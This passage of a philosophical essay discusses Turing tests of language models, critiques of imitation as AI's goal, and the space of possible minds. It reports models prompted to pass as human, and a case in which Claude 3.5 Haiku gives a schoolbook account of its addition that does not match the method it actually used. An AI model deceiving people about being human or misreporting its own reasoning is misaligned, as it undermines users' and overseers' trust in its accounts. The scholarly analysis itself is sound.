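Jones and Bergen gave the language models one of two sets of instructions. In the minimal version, they told the model that it was about to take part in a Turing test and should convince the interrogator that it was human, and they supplied some recent news and details of the game. In the longer version, they also told it to adopt the persona of an introverted young person who knows internet culture and uses slang. For comparison, they included ELIZA, a 1960s chatbot that works by simple rules.

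| Machine | Picked as human, with persona | Picked as human, without persona |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.5 | 73% | 36% |
| LLaMa-3.1-405B | 56% | 38% |
| GPT-4o | not tested | 21% |
| ELIZA | not applicable | 23% |

An interrogator who guessed at random would judge the machine to be the human half the time. When OpenAI's GPT-4.5 used the persona, interrogators in both groups judged it to be the human significantly more often than that. They were right in only 27 per cent of those games, far below the 70 per cent in Turing's forecast.

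The students and the Prolific volunteers differed more when GPT-4.5 had no persona, so whether it failed depended partly on which group was asking the questions. The students picked it as human 28 per cent of the time, which is clearly worse than chance, while the Prolific volunteers picked it 42 per cent of the time, which is not significantly worse.

The same trained GPT-4.5 model scored 73 per cent with the persona and 36 per cent without it, and only the text telling it how to behave changed. An instruction to use slang doesn't plausibly give a model the ability to think, so GPT-4.5's failures without the persona can't show that it had no intelligence. Doing well in the game is also poor evidence of intelligence. ELIZA did about as well as GPT-4o despite being far less capable, and several interrogators judged it human because they didn't expect an AI to be so rude or sarcastic.

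This doesn't make GPT-4.5 an example of Turing's unfamiliar thinker, since the experiment doesn't establish that it thinks. The failures also reveal a real limitation. Jones and Bergen infer that the models could not easily work out what would make them seem human, even though their prompt stated the aim of the game. But a person might well be bad at that too. Jones and Bergen suggest that the human witnesses might have matched GPT-4.5 if they had also received instructions to play an introverted 19-year-old.

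The successes are harder to interpret. Only 12 per cent of games included questions about knowledge or reasoning, while 61 per cent included small talk. Interrogators most often cited a witness's writing style to explain their verdicts. One of the most reliable reasons for judging a witness human was that the witness didn't know something, which fits Turing's expectation that a machine would need to make deliberate mistakes in arithmetic. Jones and Bergen conclude that the game may measure how humanlike something seems rather than how intelligent it is.

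They also argue that a model might fail for superficial reasons but couldn't succeed by superficial tricks alone, because it has to seem more human than half the real people it plays against. But if interrogators mostly judge by style, a machine might beat real people largely on style.

Jones and Bergen later repeated the experiment with 205 new volunteers from Prolific and 396 games of 15 minutes each. They replaced GPT-4.5 with GPT-5. When GPT-5 and LLaMa had the persona, interrogators picked them as human 59 and 56 per cent of the time respectively, compared with 17 per cent for ELIZA. So the successes don't seem to depend on the five-minute limit. The longer games did not include any models without the persona, so we don't know whether the persona would have made as much difference as it did in the shorter games.

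These results count against French's prediction that practically no machine would ever pass the standard game. Interrogators who asked about human experiences were among the least successful. Jones and Bergen suggest this may be because the models were trained on so much text about such experiences. Turney gives a similar explanation of how a program without a body could answer French's questions.

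But French was talking about a rigorous test, and nobody in these games used his polling method, so the interrogators had no profile of typical human answers. He also wanted between fifty and a hundred questions, while even the 15-minute games typically had only 22 messages, counting both sides. *Has AI Succeeded?* (Rapaport, 2026) borrows the philosopher Daniel Dennett's distinction between "friendly conversation" and "aggressive probing" by experts. Jones and Bergen's interrogators knew that one witness was a machine and were trying to find it, but they were not experts. French could therefore still hold that his own interrogator would catch GPT-5. But if he accepted the existing games as a full test, he would also have to accept that the models are intelligent, since he believes that passing is sufficient for intelligence.

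In *Turing-like tests for language and vision demonstrate a narrowing gap*, Zhang, Pavarino and colleagues (2026) used tests somewhat closer to French's questions, with word association as one of six tasks. They collected responses from 636 people and 37 AI systems, ran 72,191 tests with human and AI judges, and found that the gap between people and machines was narrowing. Their tests relied on judges, however, whereas French would have measured how far each player's answers were from those of the people he had polled.

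## How the idea is used in debates about non-human machine minds

### Imitation as a goal for AI

French feared that no machine would ever pass the imitation game. In *Turing Test Considered Harmful*, a 1995 conference paper, Hayes and Ford argued that AI researchers shouldn't try to build a machine that could pass it. They thought the field had made Turing's game its goal, and that people therefore dismissed useful programs as failures because they weren't much like a person.

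Hayes and Ford also dislike what a winning program would have to do. Besides talking like a human being, it would have to keep track of the impression it was making, hide any inhuman talents and persuade the judge that its human rival was the machine. They say researchers would end up with "an artificial con artist". For anyone who wants better machines, they argue, this is like gluing a beak and feathers onto an aeroplane. One winner of the Loebner competition, a contest based on the Turing test, sometimes mistyped a word on purpose and then backspaced to correct it at human speed. They note that Turing himself had a machine hide its skill at arithmetic.

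Hayes and Ford take the comparison with flight seriously. Early inventors had good reason to copy birds, because nobody knew which parts of a bird mattered. Progress came when the Wright brothers treated power-to-weight ratio, lift, stability and steering as separate problems and solved each by whatever means worked. Even the aerofoil, the wing shape that produces lift, came from experiments with artificial flyers, because a real bird's wing is too complicated to suggest the idea. Once engineers understood the aerofoil, they could recognise one in a gull's wing. Hayes and Ford expect the study of thought to develop similarly, with general principles explaining human thinking better than an attempt to replicate it would.

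French used his seagulls to complain about a test that only seagulls can pass. Hayes and Ford are concerned with what engineers should build. An aeroplane can fly at three times the speed of sound but can't land on a branch, and they expect AI programs to be similarly uneven, far better than people at some things and "curiously inept" at others. Such programs would be close to the machine in Turing's concession, but Hayes and Ford never quote it. They cite his paper and his point about arithmetic, then object that the test has no room for "weaker, different, or even stronger forms of intelligence". The objection is fair to the way the game is scored but less fair to Turing, who raised the possibility of a different form himself.

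The success of aircraft can't show that a machine with odd abilities thinks. Anyone can see that an aeroplane is in the air, even though it doesn't fly like a bird, but there is no equally obvious way to see that an unfamiliar process is thinking. Hayes and Ford don't mind this, because they want useful machines and say that what counts as "cognitive" will shift and ultimately doesn't matter, but this sets Turing's question aside without answering it.

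Hayes and Ford suggested that human conversation might always be beyond computers, which is hard to believe after the Jones and Bergen experiment. The machines that converse so well also came from a kind of imitation, since developers train language models to predict text that people have written. Hayes and Ford had described the Turing test for flight as making a machine that nobody could tell from a bird by watching it fly, and training on human text is much closer to that than to what the Wright brothers did. One could still compare language models to aircraft without feathers, because their engineers did not copy the brain in any detail.

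Their complaint about AI's goal is still current. In August 2026 José Hernández-Orallo, Katherine Collins and colleagues published "The next Turing tests" in the journal *Science*. According to CHIA's *Beyond the Turing Test* (2026), a summary from a Cambridge University AI centre, they argue that researchers gave up the test as a formal benchmark years ago but that its focus on humanlike intelligence still influences talk of general intelligence and superintelligence. They would replace a single ladder leading up to and past the human level with three standpoints:

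- Diversity: whether a system's strengths and weaknesses suit a particular role.
- Partnership: whether working with it empowers people or makes them dependent and less skilled.
- Systemicity: whether its use benefits society as a whole over time.

Only the idea of diversity among machines has much to do with Turing's concession that they might think very differently from a man, and one can discuss it too without answering his question of whether machines can think. Hayes and Ford looked forward to specialised "idiots" that would mow lawns and prepare tax returns, and one could judge such a program excellent for its role without deciding whether it thinks.

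*From Imitation to Insight*, by Villegas Moreno, Calcagno and Broestl, reports that speakers at the "Next Turing Tests" conference at King's College, Cambridge, wanted to test the processes behind a machine's behaviour rather than its ability to imitate persuasively. This would reverse the rule, stated by Newman and accepted by Turing in 1952, that nobody may go behind the scenes and criticise the method.

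The argument that imitation is a poor test of intelligence can also be used to deny that machines are intelligent. At a Royal Society meeting for the 75th anniversary of Turing's paper, the cognitive scientist Gary Marcus said that "Imitation is not the essence of intelligence". The New World's *Was the Turing Test always meaningless?* uses his remark to conclude that we still don't have AI. Hayes and Ford would accept the remark but reject the conclusion. Turing's concession doesn't support the conclusion either, because it is about machines that think but can't imitate us.

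### The space of possible minds

In 1984 the philosopher and computer scientist Aaron Sloman published "The Structure of the Space of Possible Minds". The "space" arranges minds by their similarities and differences, with human minds in one region. According to the science writer Philip Ball's *The Book of Minds* (2022), Sloman thought it obvious that minds come in more than one kind, and he wanted to draw on what people had learned from animals and from work on computers. This approach differs from Turing's and is in one way better, because animals are real examples and Turing had only an imaginary machine.

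*The Universe of Minds* (Yampolskiy, 2014) treats every mind as a piece of software and proves that there are infinitely many. This doesn't show how strange other minds might be, because an infinite set can span a small range, as the numbers between 0 and 1 do.

Murray Shanahan, an AI researcher at Imperial College London and Google DeepMind, has done the most to apply Sloman's phrase to consciousness. In *The Space of Possible Minds*, Shanahan (2018) describes a space that includes extraterrestrial minds, forms of life that could have evolved but never did, and every way people might build AI. In *Simulacra as Conscious Exotica*, Shanahan (2024) asks whether language models could be what he calls conscious exotica, conscious beings extremely unlike any animal on Earth. He credits Sloman with the idea of the space and does not cite Turing.

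Shanahan's approach comes from the philosopher Ludwig Wittgenstein. On this view, words such as "conscious" get their meaning only from what people can share, which includes behaviour and the mechanisms behind it. People must be able to meet a strange being in a common world before they can find out whether these words suit it. Shanahan imagines a featureless white cube found on the Moon. Scientists discover that the heat patterns inside it are a computation that simulates a small world with an agent moving around in it. Engineers work out how to insert an object they can control into that world. They still don't know whether the agent is conscious, but they can now start to investigate, much as a diver can with an octopus.

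If something's behaviour stayed unintelligible after everyone had done their best to understand it, Shanahan thinks the language of consciousness would not apply to it. He rejects the idea that it might still have some unimaginable form of consciousness, and he thinks no hidden fact would be left over. He calls this empty part of the space of possible minds the "void of inscrutability".

Shanahan is writing about consciousness, but if the same view holds for thinking, it limits Turing's concession. We might wrongly deny that a machine thinks because we had not yet found its plan, and we could correct that mistake with further study. But it would make no sense to say that a machine thinks in a way that nobody could ever understand.

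He considers language models a peculiar case because their behaviour is very humanlike on the surface, while what produces it is "radically exotic". A person learns language by living among other speakers, whereas a model is trained on a huge body of text to predict what comes next. It also has no single fixed character, since the same conversation could continue in many ways, and a user can go back and take another branch. Unlike the machine in Turing's concession, a language model gives humanlike answers despite its strange workings.

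Eliezer Yudkowsky, who writes about the dangers of advanced AI, uses the range of possible minds to warn against assuming that a machine would be like us. In a 2008 essay, "Artificial Intelligence as a Positive and Negative Factor in Global Risk", he argued that people predict one another by imagining themselves in the other person's place. This works fairly well because evolution gave us all much the same emotions, but nothing guarantees that it works for a machine. His example is the old science-fiction magazine covers on which a monstrous alien carries off a woman in a torn dress. The artist had given the alien a human male's tastes without noticing. Yudkowsky argues from evolution rather than from Turing, and he is concerned with what a machine would want, whereas Turing's remark is about what a machine does when it thinks.

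### Are present systems intelligent but unlike us?

The most direct recent use of Turing's idea is in *Does AI already have human-level intelligence?* (*Nature*, 2026), where Chen, Belkin and colleagues answer yes. They work in philosophy, computer science and linguistics at the University of California San Diego. (Their co-author Leon Bergen is not the Bergen of the Turing test experiment.) In their closing passage, quoted in Daily Nous' *Is Artificial General Intelligence Here?*, they paraphrase Turing, writing that he "suggested that humans might not embody the only way to be intelligent".

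Chen and his colleagues define general intelligence informally as the ability to do almost all the cognitive tasks that a human can do. They then consider three levels of increasingly demanding evidence, which Erika Johnson sets out in an article for the university. The first is ordinary literacy and conversation, enough for a Turing test. The second is winning gold medals in olympiads and solving PhD-level problems in several subjects. The third is making revolutionary discoveries, which very few people ever do. Chen and his colleagues say that current models reach the first two levels, and that this is already more than we ask of other people, whom we call intelligent without looking inside their heads.

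They also separate what intelligence needs from what humans merely happen to have, such as a body. If an alien without a body answered our questions by radio, they say, people would call it intelligent.

Although Chen and his colleagues credit Turing with the idea of another way to be intelligent, most of their argument works like his reply to the objection. They point to machines that do well at human tasks and conclude that differences in method needn't trouble us. This argument doesn't help with a thinker whose abilities are very different from ours. In a related comment on Daily Nous, Daniel Story says that their definition of general intelligence takes human abilities as its standard, yet they accuse critics of bias towards humans for requiring a body. He thinks an alien without some core human abilities might be intelligent but would not have general intelligence as they define it.

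The philosopher Tim Maudlin, in another comment there, denies that performance is enough. He says that we learn what intelligence is from our own case and credit it to others when we have reason to think they are doing something "appropriately similar", not merely producing the same answers. The table of stored replies produces the right answers but has no intelligence. A glance is enough to tell that the fruit in a shop grew on a tree, but it wouldn't be enough if many people had spent years making convincing fakes. Similarly, Maudlin thinks it is reasonable to take good answers as evidence of intelligence in a person, but not in a computer that engineers built to give them.

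If thinking requires a method much like ours, there is little room for Turing's idea that machines might think very differently. But that depends on what "appropriately" means. Maudlin says he would be readier to credit a silicon-based alien with thinking than a computer, because the alien would presumably have evolved somewhat as we did. We would know nothing about how such an alien worked, so he seems to be relying more on its history than on its method. Turing might have asked why a good education could not take the place of evolution.

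In *AI and the human mind*, a reply published in *Nature* in April 2026, Alfredo Vannacci of the University of Florence objects to treating people and language models as two black boxes and comparing their outputs. He says that we don't fully know how the human mind works, and that our concept of intelligence comes from it. But people built language models, and we know that they work by statistically predicting the next piece of text. In his view, this explains what they do without appealing to understanding. He argues that showing a machine is intelligent would require evidence that its known mechanism can't fully account for its behaviour. In his own post on the subject, *Intelligenza umana e LLM*, he adds that our ignorance about human thought doesn't mean we are also ignorant about systems we built.

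Vannacci is right that knowing how something came about can change what its behaviour is evidence for. But his test seems impossible to pass, because a machine's mechanism will presumably account for whatever the machine does. The same may be true of the brain. If neuroscientists one day explained everything a person says in terms of neurons, we would not decide that the person had never been intelligent. Turing had noticed that people stop calling something "thinking" once they can see its causes, and he did not treat this as a discovery about the machine.

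It is also unclear how much we know about how these models work. Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, says that the strategies its models learn in training are "inscrutable to us, the model's developers". Developers know the training procedure, which is the level Vannacci has in mind, but they can't tell from it how a model gets a particular answer. The teacher of Turing's proposed learning machine would be in much the same position.

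### How a language model adds 36 and 59

In 2025 researchers at Anthropic traced some of these strategies in Claude 3.5 Haiku, one of the company's smaller models. They looked for features, which are patterns of activity in the network that they could match to a meaning, and followed how some features affected others. One of their examples was 36 + 59.

The model added 36 and 59 in two ways at once. One path estimated the total, combining a number near 36 with a number near 60 to get a number near 92. The other path used only the last digits, 6 and 9, to determine that the total must end in 5. The model combined the two results and answered 95.

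The researchers then asked the model how it had got the answer. The reply described adding 6 and 9 to make 15, carrying the 1, and adding the tens. This is the method children learn at school, but the researchers had found a different one inside the network. They explain the mismatch by saying that the model learnt to add in one way and to explain addition in another, by imitating the explanations in its training text.

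Further tests suggest that the last-digit path helps produce the model's answers. The same feature for 6 and 9 was active when the model completed the year in a reference to volume 36 of a journal that began publication around 1960. When the researchers replaced it with a feature for 9 and 9, the predicted year changed from 1995 to 1998. However, their diagrams capture only part of what happens in the network, and the method isn't completely foreign to people. Many people know by heart that 6 and 9 make 15, and someone checking a bill may also estimate the total. The researchers call the model's method only "a bit different" from the standard methods people use.

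The example is almost the reverse of Turing's wrong sum in the imitation game. Turing's player introduced a human-looking mistake, while Claude gave the right total and a human-looking account of how it got there. An interrogator would have found nothing odd in the total or the account, although Claude did not use the schoolbook method.

By contrast, several studies have found language models to be very humanlike. In *Can Machines Philosophize?*, Pizzochero and Dellaferrera (2025) started with a survey in which more than 500 physicists and philosophers of science judged 30 statements, such as "Electrons exist", about whether science reveals what the world is really like. They then told a language model to impersonate each respondent and answer the same questions. On average, the model's answers differed from the human ones by only a few per cent, though they were somewhat less supportive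 of the view that science describes reality and noticeably more consistent.

The similarity in behaviour is real, but Pizzochero and Dellaferrera produced some of it themselves by writing instructions that reflected each person's background and beliefs. Similar averages can also hide differences between individuals. The study compared answers, so it doesn't show whether the model reached them as a physicist would.

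Training on human text explains how a model can write so much like us without working the way we do. During training, the model is scored on how much probability it gives to the words a person actually wrote, regardless of how it arrives at them. The text contains many correct sums and many explanations of how to carry digits, but no record of what went on in the writers' brains. A model can therefore learn to produce the sums by one process and the explanations by another.

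Training could also lead a language model to a humanlike method, since copying some part of how people think might be an efficient way to predict what they write. Hussain, Mata and Wulff (2025), in *A rebuttal of two common deflationary stances against LLM cognition*, say that language models are arguably the most predictive models of human cognition available, and they object to dismissing them as "just next-token predictors". But good predictions can come from a process unlike the thing predicted, as with Turing's digital computer imitating an analyser. Researchers have to look inside a model to find out whether its method is humanlike, and they have to do this separately for each ability.

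### Consciousness, goals and understanding

Turing asked only whether a machine's thinking could be very different from a man's, which is a narrower question than many of these debates address. He didn't predict that it would be or estimate how likely that was, and even his letter to Worsley did not specify how large the difference would be. *The Turing Deception* (2022) reprints his question in full alongside answers from ChatGPT.

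Turing doesn't mention consciousness in the passage, so someone who wants to argue that a machine has strange experiences, rather than strange methods, needs a theory of consciousness or something like Shanahan's account of how we use the word "consciousness". A method can also be very different from ours and still be understandable. Before anyone traced how Claude 3.5 Haiku adds, it would have been fair to call its method unknown, but it can now be explained in a paragraph.

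People who agree that machines need not resemble us have reached opposite conclusions about the danger of machines with unfamiliar goals. In a footnote, Hayes and Ford suggest that people fear superintelligent machines because they imagine them with superhuman political ambition and open to human moral temptation. They add that even the imitation game does not require a machine to be like that. Yudkowsky also warns against expecting human motives in a machine, but he thinks this habit makes people underestimate the danger. He argues that a machine that did not hate us might still use things we need for some purpose of its own. His argument also needs claims about how capable the machine would be, what it would be trying to do and whether anyone could stop it, and none of these follows from the fact that it thinks differently.

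Claude's addition shows that an unusual method can easily serve an ordinary goal. Claude combines an estimate of the total ("near 92") with its last digit ("ends in 5"). A teacher would not recommend this method, but it gives the total that the user asked for. A machine could equally well carry every digit as a child does while working out how to do something that nobody wanted.
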